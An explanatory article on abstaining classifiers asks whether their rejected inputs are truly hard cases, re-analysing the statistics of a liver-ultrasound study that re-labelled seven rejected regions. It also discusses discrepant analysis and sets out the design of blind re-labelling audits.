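# Are a classifier's abstentions really hard cases? Checking rejected inputs by expert re-labelling

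## What is an abstention, and what makes an input hard?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take measurements of a tumour and return "benign" or "malignant". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when its answer is little better than a guess. A classifier with a *reject option* can also return "no answer", which is called an *abstention* or rejection. An input that it assigns to a class is an *accepted input*.

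The idea dates from the 1950s. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), C. K. Chow derived the best rule for abstaining when each abstention carries a fixed penalty in a 1957 article on character recognition. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a general relation between such a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

Abstention appeals most where a wrong answer does harm. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists job screening, predictive policing, medical diagnosis and credit scoring as fields where no answer can be better than a risky one. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) cites work on cancer, COVID-19 and liver disease. In these settings, a classifier that abstains typically hands the input to a person, and its makers often make the reassuring claim that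 experts also find the rejected inputs hard.

An auditor can test that claim by having experts label the rejected inputs afresh, without seeing the *original labels* (those in the dataset used for training or scoring), and comparing each *re-label* with the original. The meaning of "hard" determines what this comparison can prove, and because the word can mean several things, the claim is really several claims. Separating them requires some knowledge of how a classifier comes to reject an input.

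### Scores and thresholds

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, splits the system into a predictor, which picks a class, and a rejector, which decides whether to release the answer. In the most familiar design, the predictor gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the rejector treats the highest score as the confidence and rejects the input if that score is below a set threshold. If a tumour scores 0.62 for malignant and 0.38 for benign, and the threshold is 0.8, the system abstains. *Model uncertainty*, the opposite of confidence, is the general name for any score computed from a model that is meant to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong.

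Other designs exist, and the differences matter for an audit. A rejector can filter inputs before the predictor runs, or a single model can learn "reject" as one more class. Schuster describes a version of the second design in which people label some training images "abstention" by hand, for instance because they are blurry or show only part of the dog. Because people chose those labels, the classifier would tend to reject images that people consider difficult, whereas a classifier that applies a threshold to a score might not.

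### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a classifier with a reject option performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it accepts, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs. Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts input x and 0 if it rejects it, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then coverage is E[g(X)], the average of g over all inputs, and selective risk is E[ℓ · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

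A hypothetical classifier reads 1,000 scans and would get 100 wrong if it had to answer every time. With a threshold, it rejects 200 scans, including 60 of the 100 it would have got wrong.

| | Scans | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepted | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Rejected | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%, half the classifier's error rate when it cannot abstain. If it had rejected 200 scans at random, it would have removed about 20 of the errors, and the error rate on the rest would have stayed at 10%. A perfect rejector would have withheld exactly the 100 wrong answers, giving 90% coverage and zero selective risk.

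In the bottom row, the classifier had the right answer for 140 of the 200 scans it rejected. These numbers are invented, but real classifiers can also be right about many of the inputs they are least confident about. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed a test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which more than two dozen systems read 58,646 handwritten digits and reported a confidence for each. The efficiency figures in their report imply that, for a typical system, about half the answers in its least confident 2% were right.

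Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and the error rate on the inputs the classifier still answers, known as selective risk. Researchers usually plot one against the other, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls the plot an error-reject curve. Neither end of the curve is much use. For example, a classifier can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing.

### Chow's rule

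Where to put the threshold depends on the penalty for abstaining. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for an abstention. If the more likely class for an input has probability p, answering with that class has an expected penalty of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. Abstaining has a penalty of c whatever the true class is. It is therefore better to abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c. At p = 1 − c, the two options are equally good. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any set of error penalties, which is to reject an input when the smallest expected penalty among the possible answers exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

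With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. For an input with p = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05 if the classifier answers and 0.2 if it abstains, so it should answer. With p = 0.7, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.2, so it should abstain. For the 1,000 scans above, answering everything gives a total loss of 100. Rejecting 200 of them gives a total of 80, with 40 from the abstentions and 40 from the remaining errors.

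With two classes, c has to be below 0.5 for the option to be worth having, because the likelier of two classes never has a probability under one half. The same fact has a consequence that the phrase "hard cases" tends to hide. At c = 0.2 every rejected input has a p somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. For no single one of them is the classifier more likely to be wrong than right. The expected error rate among the rejected inputs lies between 20% and 50%, and Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, turn the lower limit into a bound on the number of abstentions: a classifier that errs on 10% of inputs when it must always answer can reject at most half of them at this threshold. (With many classes the likeliest one can fall below one half, and then an error may indeed be the better bet.)

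Under this rule, rejection also depends on the penalty for abstaining. The classifier accepts an input with p = 0.9 if the penalty is 0.2 and rejects it if the penalty is 0.05. Many developers don't set a penalty. They fix the highest selective risk they will tolerate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on expected loss, with some randomisation for inputs exactly at the cut-off. But a developer who fixes coverage at 90% will get abstentions on a tenth of the inputs even if all the inputs are easy.

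Chow's rule is optimal if it uses the true probabilities, but a real classifier only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In that situation, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to derive the threshold from the classifier's measured rates of true and false positives. The low score behind an abstention can therefore reflect a difficult input or a poor estimate, and the score alone does not show which.

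### Near the boundary, or far from the data

Researchers distinguish two reasons for rejecting an input. In *ambiguity rejection*, the input lies near the boundary between classes, so more than one answer looks likely. In *novelty rejection*, it lies far from anything in the training data, so no answer can be trusted much.

Schuster's examples of novelty are a dog-breed classifier that receives a picture of a cat, or of a dog in the snow when all its training photographs were taken in summer. Broken sensors, deliberately misleading inputs and gradual change in the population can also produce novel inputs. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data, though a doctor may find such patients straightforward. Detecting novelty generally requires only the inputs' positions relative to each other, not labels, so a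 novelty rejector has no information about which inputs people find hard to label. A plain threshold on class scores may miss novel inputs because, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, most models trained only to separate classes contain no information about how common an input is.

Ruggieri and Pugnana connect these reasons with two sorts of uncertainty. They assign ambiguity rejection to *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is in the data. The outcome is partly random given what the classifier can measure, so more training examples will not help. They assign novelty rejection to *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could be reduced by more or better training.

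That pairing is only approximate. Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes for ambiguity rejection. The classes may really overlap, or the model may be too simple for the task, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved border. In the straight-line case, the input is near the model's boundary because the boundary is in the wrong place, so the rejection reflects ignorance.

Even a real overlap between classes depends on what the classifier measures. Schuster illustrates ambiguity with tumours plotted on two measurements, the smallest perimeter of a cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points on its outline. Where benign and malignant tumours overlap on that plot, no classifier using only those two measurements can separate them. A pathologist with the whole slide has much more information. "Ambiguity rejection" therefore means that the input is ambiguous given the classifier's measurements.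 This differs from an *ambiguous input*, whose content leaves competent experts with more than one defensible label.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The abstentions are hard cases" can mean any of these things about a rejected input:

- The classifier would have erred if it had answered.
- Experts disagree about the label.
- The input does not settle the label.

These claims are often true together, which is presumably why people treat them as the same. If a scan leaves the diagnosis open, radiologists will often disagree about it, and any classifier will get many such scans wrong. But none of the claims implies another, as some invented cases show.

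The dog in the snow is a husky. The classifier's best guess is Labrador, so it would have been wrong if it had answered, but the score is low enough that it abstains. Any breeder recognises the dog at once, though, and the photograph is unambiguous.

Suppose an X-ray shows a small but unmistakable fracture near its edge. The classifier's top class is "fracture", with a score of 0.7, so it abstains at a threshold of 0.8. Two of four radiologists report the fracture and two overlook it, but all four agree once someone points to the spot. The experts initially disagreed even though the image was enough to determine the label, and the classifier's top class was correct.

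Finally, suppose that of every four lumps with a certain appearance on a scan, three prove benign at biopsy and one malignant. The classifier's probability for "benign" is 0.75, so at c = 0.2 it abstains. Every radiologist labels one such lump "benign" because that is more likely, and the biopsy confirms it. The radiologists made no error and did not disagree, but the image still does not determine the label, because another lump that looks the same may be malignant.

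These cases need different responses from whoever receives them. One competent reader is enough for the husky, but the fracture needs a second reader, or at least one who takes more time. The lump needs a biopsy, because more readers will not help. A hospital that treats all its abstentions as the same kind of hard case will waste expert time on some patients and rely on one opinion for others who needed a further test.

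Showing that the classifier would have erred on a rejected input requires the answer it would have given and a trustworthy label to compare it with. The answer is easy to obtain if a predictor computed it before the input was rejected, but may be impossible to obtain if a single model output "reject" instead of an answer. If the original label is wrong, a correct answer will be counted as an error.

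Using expert disagreement to measure how hard an input is requires at least two experts to label it independently. It also requires a *control arm*, a set of accepted inputs re-labelled in the same way, because experts sometimes disagree about easy inputs too.

Showing that the input leaves the label open is harder. Counting votes cannot show this, as the example of the unanimous radiologists makes clear. One method is to check whether inputs that look alike have different outcomes, using outside evidence such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness. Another is to ask experts for every label they could defend. Geist and Wilkinson suggested a similar method for handwriting, in which readers first type a question mark for any unclear digit, then see those digits again and press two keys where two readings are plausible.

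Developers mostly offer none of this. They usually report that accuracy is higher on the accepted inputs, which does bear on the first bullet above. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates on accepted and rejected inputs (in the earlier example, 10% = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%), so a classifier that does better than average on the inputs it accepts must do worse than average on those it rejects. This is true of the rejected inputs as a group, and most of the individual answers may still be right.

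It has no bearing on the other two claims, because the calculation uses no expert reading of the rejected inputs beyond the original label. The radiologists could be unanimous about all 200 rejected scans or evenly split on every one, and selective risk would be 5% either way. Franc and colleagues note that predictions on rejected inputs do not count towards selective risk, and so can be arbitrary. One entrant in the handwriting test deliberately submitted an illegal character, which could only be scored as wrong, for 90% of the images that its system rejected at one setting. Geist and Wilkinson observe that this made the system's rejection look far more efficient than that of other systems, but raised its error rate when nothing was rejected. The classifier "would have erred" on those digits whether or not they were hard to read.

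The same report contains an early attempt to compare a machine's difficulties with a person's. Geist and Wilkinson distinguish digits that are ambiguous between writers and readers from digits that are ambiguous for the system, and define an ideal system as one for which the two coincide on every image. Geist then read the first 10,000 digits himself. He typed a question mark for 1.22% of them and misread 0.35% of the rest. When the best machine rejected the same share, its error rate on the digits it accepted was more than four times his. So the machines were rejecting digits that Geist found clear, misreading digits that he read correctly, or both. The rates do not show which, because the report does not match his question marks to the machines' rejections image by image. Because Geist was the only reader, the report also cannot show whether a second person would have marked the same digits.

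## What did the liver ultrasound audit show?

Geist and Wilkinson could compare a person's difficulties with a machine's only as overall rates, but a later study of liver ultrasound in Pakistan gave an expert the images that a classifier had rejected. In *Machine Learning with Abstention for Automated Liver Disease Diagnosis*, Hamid, Asif and colleagues (2017) trained the classifier to sort scans into normal and abnormal, and it abstained on seven. A radiologist labelled those seven without seeing the original labels, and gave three of them the opposite label to the original.

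The re-reading takes up one paragraph of a short paper that is mainly about an algorithm, so it can't be expected to have the rigour of a clinical trial. It is still worth working through because it is an early example of the audit in its simplest form, and it is small enough to check every figure by hand.

### How the classifier abstains

Hamid and colleagues had 99 ultrasound images, 43 from healthy people and 56 from people with fatty liver disease or an uneven ("heterogeneous") liver texture. A medical expert picked 114 regions of 64 × 64 pixels from these images and labelled each one normal or abnormal. The classifier received each region as 4,096 brightness values, one per pixel.

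The classifier computes two numbers from those values. The sign of the first, h(x), gives the class, with positive for abnormal and negative for normal. The classifier releases that answer only if the second number, r(x), is positive, and otherwise abstains. Each number is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with its own set of weights. Hamid and colleagues took this design from Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri. It differs from a threshold on a confidence score because a region can have a large positive h(x) and still have a negative r(x).

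Training sets both groups of weights together. Let y be +1 for an abnormal region and −1 for a normal one, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The loss for one region is

1[y·h(x) ≤ 0] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0].

The penalties are those of Chow's rule, with c for an abstention. This loss jumps from one value to another, so an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps has no slope to follow. Hamid and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on it that has no jumps:

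max(0, 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − βr(x))), where β = 1/(1 − 2c).

When the middle term is the largest, r(x) is too high for a wrong or barely right answer, so training lowers it, which makes the classifier less likely to release the answer. When the last term is the largest, r(x) is too low, so training raises it. The downward push always has strength ½, while the upward push has strength cβ, which is 0.125 at c = 0.1 and 4.5 at c = 0.45. This largely explains the behaviour that Hamid and colleagues report, in which the classifier rejected everything at c = 0.1 and nothing at c = 0.5. At c = 0.45 it rejected seven regions.

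They tested the classifier on each region in turn after training it on all the others, so it never had access to the label of the region it was classifying. The training and test data were not fully separate, though. There were 114 regions on 99 images, so some images must have supplied more than one, and the classifier was sometimes trained on one region of a liver and tested on another region of the same liver.

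### Did the abstentions prevent errors?

Hamid and colleagues compared their model with two standard classifiers that never abstain. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar region in the training data. A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, and is much like h(x) without r(x). The last row below gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal region gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, and is 50% for guessing.

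| | Nearest neighbour | Support vector machine | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 21 | 23 | 2 |
| Abstentions | none | none | 7 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| AUC | 57% | 84% | 99% |

The abstaining model answered for 107 of 114 regions, a coverage of 94%, and mislabelled 2 of those 107, a selective risk of just under 2%. Hamid and colleagues write that the other two classifiers mislabelled the seven remaining regions, while their model abstained because its confidence was low. This is the first of the three claims about hard cases, that the classifier would have erred if it had answered.

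Seven abstentions cannot explain the whole improvement, however. The support vector machine made 23 errors. Even if these included all seven rejected regions and both of the abstaining model's errors, the abstaining model classified the other 14 correctly. So at least 14 of the 21 eliminated errors disappeared because h(x) had become a better predictor.

The reason for the improvement is unclear. Changing c retrains both h(x) and r(x), so their effects are hard to separate, and Hamid and colleagues report that with no abstentions the model performs about as well as the support vector machine. Luck may also have contributed, because they plotted performance against c using the same 114 regions and then singled out c = 0.45. Choosing a good point on a curve this way makes the classifier look better than it would on new scans.

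Earlier work also casts doubt on the idea that these seven regions could not be classified correctly. Hamid and colleagues compare their results with those of an older liver classifier, which uses more elaborate features than raw pixels. It made two errors and never abstained. They say it used the same data as theirs, but its percentages imply about 90 images, not 114 regions. If the seven rejected regions were in that data, the older classifier gave the original label for at least five of them.

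### The second reading

Of the three regions whose labels changed, one went from normal to abnormal and two from abnormal to normal. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the rejected cases were "indeed difficult to classify even for trained medical experts", and suggest referring such patients for CT, biopsy or elastography (a scan that measures liver stiffness).

There is a good case for that conclusion. The classifier picked the seven regions from pixels alone, with no information about their labels or which scans had given the radiologist trouble. A radiologist who looks again at a clear picture should nearly always give the same answer, but this one contradicted three of the seven labels in the dataset. If he would have contradicted only one label in twenty on ordinary scans, the chance of three or more contradictions among any seven would be about 0.4%. That would strongly suggest that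 the classifier had found scans on which his judgement was unusually unreliable.

But the same three regions also weaken the claim that abstaining prevented errors. Hamid and colleagues write that the standard classifiers got all seven regions wrong, judged by the original labels. There are only two classes, so if that is true, the classifiers gave the same answer on the three changed regions as the radiologist did on his second look. If his second look was right, forced answers would have been correct on those three. If the original labels were right, he misread three of the seven scans. If neither can be trusted, we can't tell whether the abstentions prevented three errors or withheld three correct answers.

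### Which seven regions?

All the figures so far come from a preprint. For the version in the conference proceedings, Hamid and colleagues repeated the experiment with five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five groups and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. The nearly perfect result did not recur, and the model had to reject 53% of the examples to reach an AUC of 95% on those it accepted. With 21% rejected the AUC was 93%, and with 4% rejected it was 91%, compared with 87% for the support vector machine.

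Hamid and colleagues still report seven re-read cases and three changed labels, in the same directions as before, but they now describe the cases as "7 test cases from 53% of data". Fifty-three per cent of 114 regions is about 60, and they give no rule for choosing seven of the 60. The other two settings would not produce seven abstentions either, since 4% is about five regions and 21% is about 24. Most likely they carried the seven over from the preprint and did not repeat the re-reading.

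This affects what "three in seven" measures. In the preprint, the seven are all the regions that the classifier rejected, under a test that its makers later replaced. In the published paper, they are about an eighth of the rejected regions. If somebody picked them because they looked doubtful, the three changes don't reliably show how many of the other 53 or so would change.

The conclusion is also less plausible for the published classifier. It declined to classify more than half the data, and scans that a specialist can't read are unlikely to be that common. If they were, the specialist's labels would be unreliable for half the dataset, and the accuracy that Hamid and colleagues measured against those labels would mean little. The rest of this discussion assumes, more charitably, that the seven were a complete set.

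### One radiologist, twice

Hamid and colleagues identify the re-reader by his initials, DS, which belong to Durre Sabih, a co-author who also acquired all 99 images. He is the only author credited with medical work, which the contributions note describes as "medical data collection, annotation and supervision". He therefore probably supplied the original labels too, in which case the audit compared his new labels with his own earlier ones.

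So the audit probably measured *intra-rater disagreement*, which is how often one expert disagrees with his own earlier answers. The second claim about hard cases, that experts disagree, concerns *inter-rater disagreement*, between different people. The two rates can differ widely. In *Sonographic assessment of fatty liver* (Cengiz, Sentürk and colleagues, 2014), two radiologists graded the livers of 113 patients as normal, mildly, moderately or severely fatty, and graded the same images again a month later. One repeated her own grade in 51% of cases and the other in 68%, but they agreed with each other in only about 40%.

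Having the same person read the scans twice could distort the result in either direction. Even with the labels withheld, a radiologist might recognise a patient he had scanned himself and would then tend to repeat his first answer. But Sabih supervised the project and may have known that the classifier had rejected all seven scans, and expecting them to be difficult could have made him look harder for reasons to doubt them. Hamid and colleagues do not report how much time passed between the readings or what Sabih knew about the selection, so readers cannot judge the size of either effect.

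In the published paper, Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that relying on labels from a single expert is a weakness of work in this field. They had 12 experienced medical experts label 34 ultrasound images, and scored each expert against the group's consensus. The average AUC was below 80%, and the best was 89.5%. Experts clearly differ a good deal in how they read these images, and the scores understate the disagreement because each expert's own vote counted towards the consensus. But the paper doesn't compare the images that divided the experts with the images that the classifier rejected. That comparison would have given direct evidence on the second claim, which one man's re-reading cannot provide.

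### How much can seven regions show?

Labels changed for three of the seven regions, a rate of 43%. This is a very rough estimate of how often labels would change on other scans that such a classifier might reject.

A standard calculation shows how loose. Suppose that the radiologist would change the label of a rejected region with some fixed probability p, and that each region is independent of the others. The probability of exactly k changes in seven is then

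C(7, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k regions change. There are 35 ways to choose three. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every value of p that the result does not rule out. To find its lower end, start with p near zero, where three changes would be very surprising, and raise it until the chance of three *or more* changes reaches 2.5%. This happens at p = 9.9%. To find the upper end, keep raising p until the chance of three *or fewer* changes has dropped to 2.5%, which happens at 81.6%.

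The result is consistent with a radiologist changing the label of one in ten rejected scans, or of four in five. If any two of the seven regions came from the same liver, they would not be independent, and the sample would provide even less information.

### The missing base rate

The interval is wide, and even a precise rate of 43% would be hard to interpret because nobody re-labelled any of the 107 accepted regions as a control.

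Suppose Sabih would change his answer on 20% of scans of any kind. The chance of no change in seven is 0.8⁷, or 0.21. The chance of exactly one is 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or 0.37, and the chance of exactly two is 21 × 0.2² × 0.8⁵, or 0.28. These add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 for three or more. Seven regions chosen at random would therefore produce at least as many changed answers as the published result about once in seven attempts. If his ordinary rate were 10%, the chance would be 0.026, or about once in 39.

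By convention, a probability below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect, so the audit's result counts as evidence at 10% but not at 20%. Other studies of liver ultrasound give some idea of which figure is closer to the truth for radiologists.

The closest match is *Inter- and intra-observer agreement in ultrasound diagnosis of steatotic liver disease* (Spencer-Sandino, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which used scans of Chilean women with gallstones. It included duplicate scans from 34 randomly selected patients so that readers would unknowingly judge the same images twice. When asked whether the liver was fatty, a radiologist gave the same answer both times for 81.3% of the 32 scans they considered usable. A radiology technician did so for 81.8% of 33, which means each reader changed six answers.

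Cengiz and colleagues cite an older study by Strauss and colleagues, in which readers repeated their own answer on whether fat was present in 76% of cases and agreed with each other in 72%. Readers in the Cengiz study changed their answers more often, but they chose among four grades, which gave them more ways to change an answer. Hamid and colleagues also cite the Strauss study, as evidence of "large inter- and intra-expert variability", but they do not apply it to the seven re-labelled regions.

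Fresh readers disagreed with the recorded readings more often than the original reader did. Two Chilean technicians checked the set of 34 patients, and about 36% of their answers differed from the original readings. An American radiologist checked 407 scans and disagreed with the original reading on 59%, nearly always because the radiologist found no fat where the on-site technician had reported some. The radiologist had only still images, whereas the on-site technicians had examined the patients in person.

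| Ordinary change rate | Source of the rate | Chance of three or more changes in seven |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | assumed | 0.026 |
| 18–19% | Spencer-Sandino and colleagues, same reader twice | 0.12–0.13 |
| 20% | assumed | 0.15 |
| 24% | Strauss and colleagues, same reader twice | 0.22 |
| 35% | Spencer-Sandino and colleagues, technician against original reading | 0.47 |
| 59% | Spencer-Sandino and colleagues, radiologist against original reading | 0.89 |

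Three changed labels out of seven would not be unusual at any of the published rates in this table. In the last row, a competent radiologist overturned a larger share of the labels on scans that no classifier had selected than Sabih did on the rejected scans.

None of these rates is Sabih's, though, and they come from other hospitals and other patients. Heavy patients make for poor images, and 96% of the Chilean women had a large waist. There were also few duplicates, so the radiologist's own rate of change could be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. Cengiz and colleagues excluded patients with an uneven liver texture, whom the Pakistani dataset includes. Readers are sometimes much more consistent. In *Hepatic steatosis*, a comparison of ultrasound with tissue samples, three observers' overall impressions had a Kendall coefficient of 0.90, where 1 means that they all ranked the patients identically.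 Observers can rank patients alike and still draw the line between normal and fatty in different places, so this does not translate directly into a change rate. If Sabih was that consistent, his true rate on accepted regions might have been low enough to make the seven stand out, but only re-reading some of those regions could settle this.

### What would a perfect rejector have produced?

Three changes in seven regions is close to what theory predicts for an ideal classifier. Under Chow's rule, a penalty of c = 0.45 puts the threshold at 0.55. With two classes, a classifier that had the true probabilities would reject only regions where the likelier class has a probability p between 0.5 and 0.55. If the original label and the re-label were independent draws with these probabilities, they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which lies between 0.495 and 0.5. Seven such regions would give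 about 3.5 changes on average.

This agreement is only weak evidence for an ideal rejector, because other explanations predict three changes nearly as well. The probability of exactly three changes in seven is 0.27 if the true change rate is a half, as it would be for an ideal rejector, and 0.11 if it is 20%, as it might be from ordinary inconsistency. The result therefore favours the ideal rejector over ordinary inconsistency by a factor of about 2.4. One of the Chilean technicians departed from the original readings 35% of the time, and that rate also gives a probability of 0.27, so the result does not favour the ideal rejector over it.

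The prediction rests on the doubtful assumption that experts label scans at random. A consistent reader may give a finely balanced image the same label every time, as with the lump that every radiologist called benign. In that case, even a perfect rejector would produce no changed labels.

### Re-reading some accepted regions

Suppose Sabih had also re-read seven accepted regions, mixed in with the others, and changed none of them. Three changes against none would still not be a clear difference under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups.

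The test assumes that rejection is unrelated to label changes, so any three of the 14 regions were equally likely to be the three whose labels changed. There are 364 ways to choose three regions from 14, and in 35 of them all three are among the seven rejected regions, a probability of 0.096. A two-sided test also counts results at least as unlikely in the other direction. The three changes were just as likely to all fall among the seven accepted regions, so the total probability is 0.19. A difference this large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one audit in five.

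With 20 accepted regions and again no changes, there are 2,925 ways to choose three regions from 27. Still only 35 of them put all three changes among the rejected, which gives 0.012. No result in the other direction is as unlikely as that, so nothing needs adding. Twenty more readings of small grey squares, from the 107 available, would have turned an anecdote into respectable evidence that this radiologist was less consistent on the regions the classifier rejected. (How many readings an audit needs in general is a matter for its design.)

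It would have done so only if he had hardly ever changed his mind about the accepted ones. One change among the 20 would raise the p-value to 0.042, and two would raise it to 0.091. Four changes would raise it to 0.33, and that is about the rate at which the readers of the Chilean duplicates contradicted themselves.

The outcome is just as sensitive to the rejected regions. The table below shows what happens if Sabih had given one answer differently.

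| Changed labels among the seven | Exact 95% interval | Chance of so many or more at an ordinary rate of 10% | At an ordinary rate of 20% | Fisher's test against 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% to 71% | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.060 |
| 3 (actual) | 10% to 82% | 0.026 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 18% to 90% | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

Two changes would be too few for a significant result at the 0.05 level on any test in the table, but four would be enough on all of them, including the test that assumes an ordinary change rate of 20%.

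One answer could plausibly change if these images were read again. When the two readers in the Chilean study disagreed with their own earlier grades, they had switched between no fat and mild fat, a judgement that depends on whether the liver looks brighter than the kidney beside it. Cengiz and colleagues print the scans of a 36-year-old woman whose liver one radiologist graded as normal and, a month later, as mildly fatty.

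## How should a blind re-labelling audit be designed?

The liver audit had no control group of accepted inputs, so nobody could tell whether three changed labels in seven were unusual. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have argued about a closely related omission since the 1990s, and their dispute shows that this omission can mislead even when the second reading is perfect.

### Re-testing only the disagreements

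By the mid-1990s, laboratories were using DNA tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. The established method, growing the bacterium in culture, misses some infections, so when a DNA test was positive and the culture negative, either could be wrong. Many researchers ran a further test on only the specimens where the two disagreed, replaced the culture result wherever the further test contradicted it, and recalculated the DNA test's accuracy. This is called *discrepant analysis*.

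The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises test makers against it. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example in which 220 people take both a new test and an older one.

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| + | − | 5 | 5 | 0 |
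| − | + | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| − | − | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree on nine of 220 people. Suppose a perfect third test matches the new test on eight of those nine and the older test on one. Correcting the older test's eight mistakes raises agreement from 211 people (95.9%) to 219 (99.5%). But nobody re-tests the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests are wrong on seven of them. The new test is therefore wrong on eight people, and the re-testing finds only one of those errors.

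The next table shows the effect on *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative. The last column uses the perfect test for all 220 people.

| | Before re-testing | After re-testing nine people | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
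| Overall agreement (true value: accuracy) | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Apparent agreement cannot fall when only the disagreements are re-tested. The FDA points out that even settling each disagreement by a coin toss would raise it. In this example, coin tosses would raise it to about 98% on average.

Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, criticised the chlamydia studies on the same grounds, and noted that the estimates are too high even when the further test is perfect. A later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, also objects on principle that a new test's results should not help determine who is truly ill when the test's own accuracy is in question.

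Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that simply trusting culture may give more biased estimates. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the two approaches, using the version of discrepant analysis in which only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture get a further test. Its bias for specificity was small and generally less than with culture. They were more cautious about sensitivity, because that estimate depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

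In the FDA's example, re-testing only the disagreements improves the specificity estimate, which goes from about 2 percentage points too low to less than 1 point too high. It also worsens the sensitivity estimate, which goes from about 5 points too high to more than 11 points too high. A researcher who has re-tested only the disagreements cannot measure either error, so the possibility of improvement is a weak defence of the method in practice.

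Some laboratories still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after further testing of 62 disagreements, although 34 remained unresolved. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, the same kind of re-testing raised a DNA test's apparent specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a more careful approach. A third test matched the new system on 55 of 86 disagreements and the older system on 31, but the researchers reclassified nothing because they had run the third test only on the disagreements.

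A classifier's developer can make the same mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented scans, the classifier accepts 800 and gets 40 of those wrong according to the original labels. Suppose experts re-label only those 40 and agree with the classifier on 10. Selective risk then appears to fall from 5% to 3.75%. But the classifier was trained on labels of the same kind and may have learned some of their mistakes. If 20 of the 760 labels it matched are also wrong, it made 30 + 20 = 50 errors on the accepted scans, and its selective risk is 6.25%.

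### Fix the classifier and the threshold

An auditor has to fix the threshold before the audit starts because it determines which inputs count as rejected. An auditor who can still change it after seeing the re-labels can choose the value that makes the rejected inputs look hardest. If rejected and accepted inputs are in fact equally hard, a single test at the 0.05 level will give a false positive in about 5% of audits, but five independent tests will give at least one in about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Testing five neighbouring thresholds raises the rate by less because they share most of their inputs, but the rate is still above 5%.

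The inputs should come from data not used to train the classifier or set the threshold. A classifier can memorise labels from its training data, so it may accept a hard input from that data with high confidence.

The classifier must also stay the same, which takes some care with a commercial model hosted by someone else. Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026), in *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, compared three chatbots with specialists' classifications of 105 patients with advanced gum disease. They locked the dataset before the first chatbot session and recorded the version name shown on screen at every session, but they warn that a company can change a model without changing its name. An auditor can avoid this problem by running the classifier once on every input and storing the scores.

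### Draw rejected and accepted inputs at known rates

*Partial verification bias* can arise when the result of the test under study affects who receives the better test. An auditor who re-labels only the rejected inputs creates an extreme case, because no accepted input gets a second reading.

Re-labelling every input would remove the problem, and may be practical for small datasets. Otherwise, the auditor can draw a random sample from each group and record the sampling rates. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 scans draws 60 of the 200 rejected scans and 60 of the 800 accepted ones, and experts change 24 labels in the rejected sample and 9 in the accepted sample.

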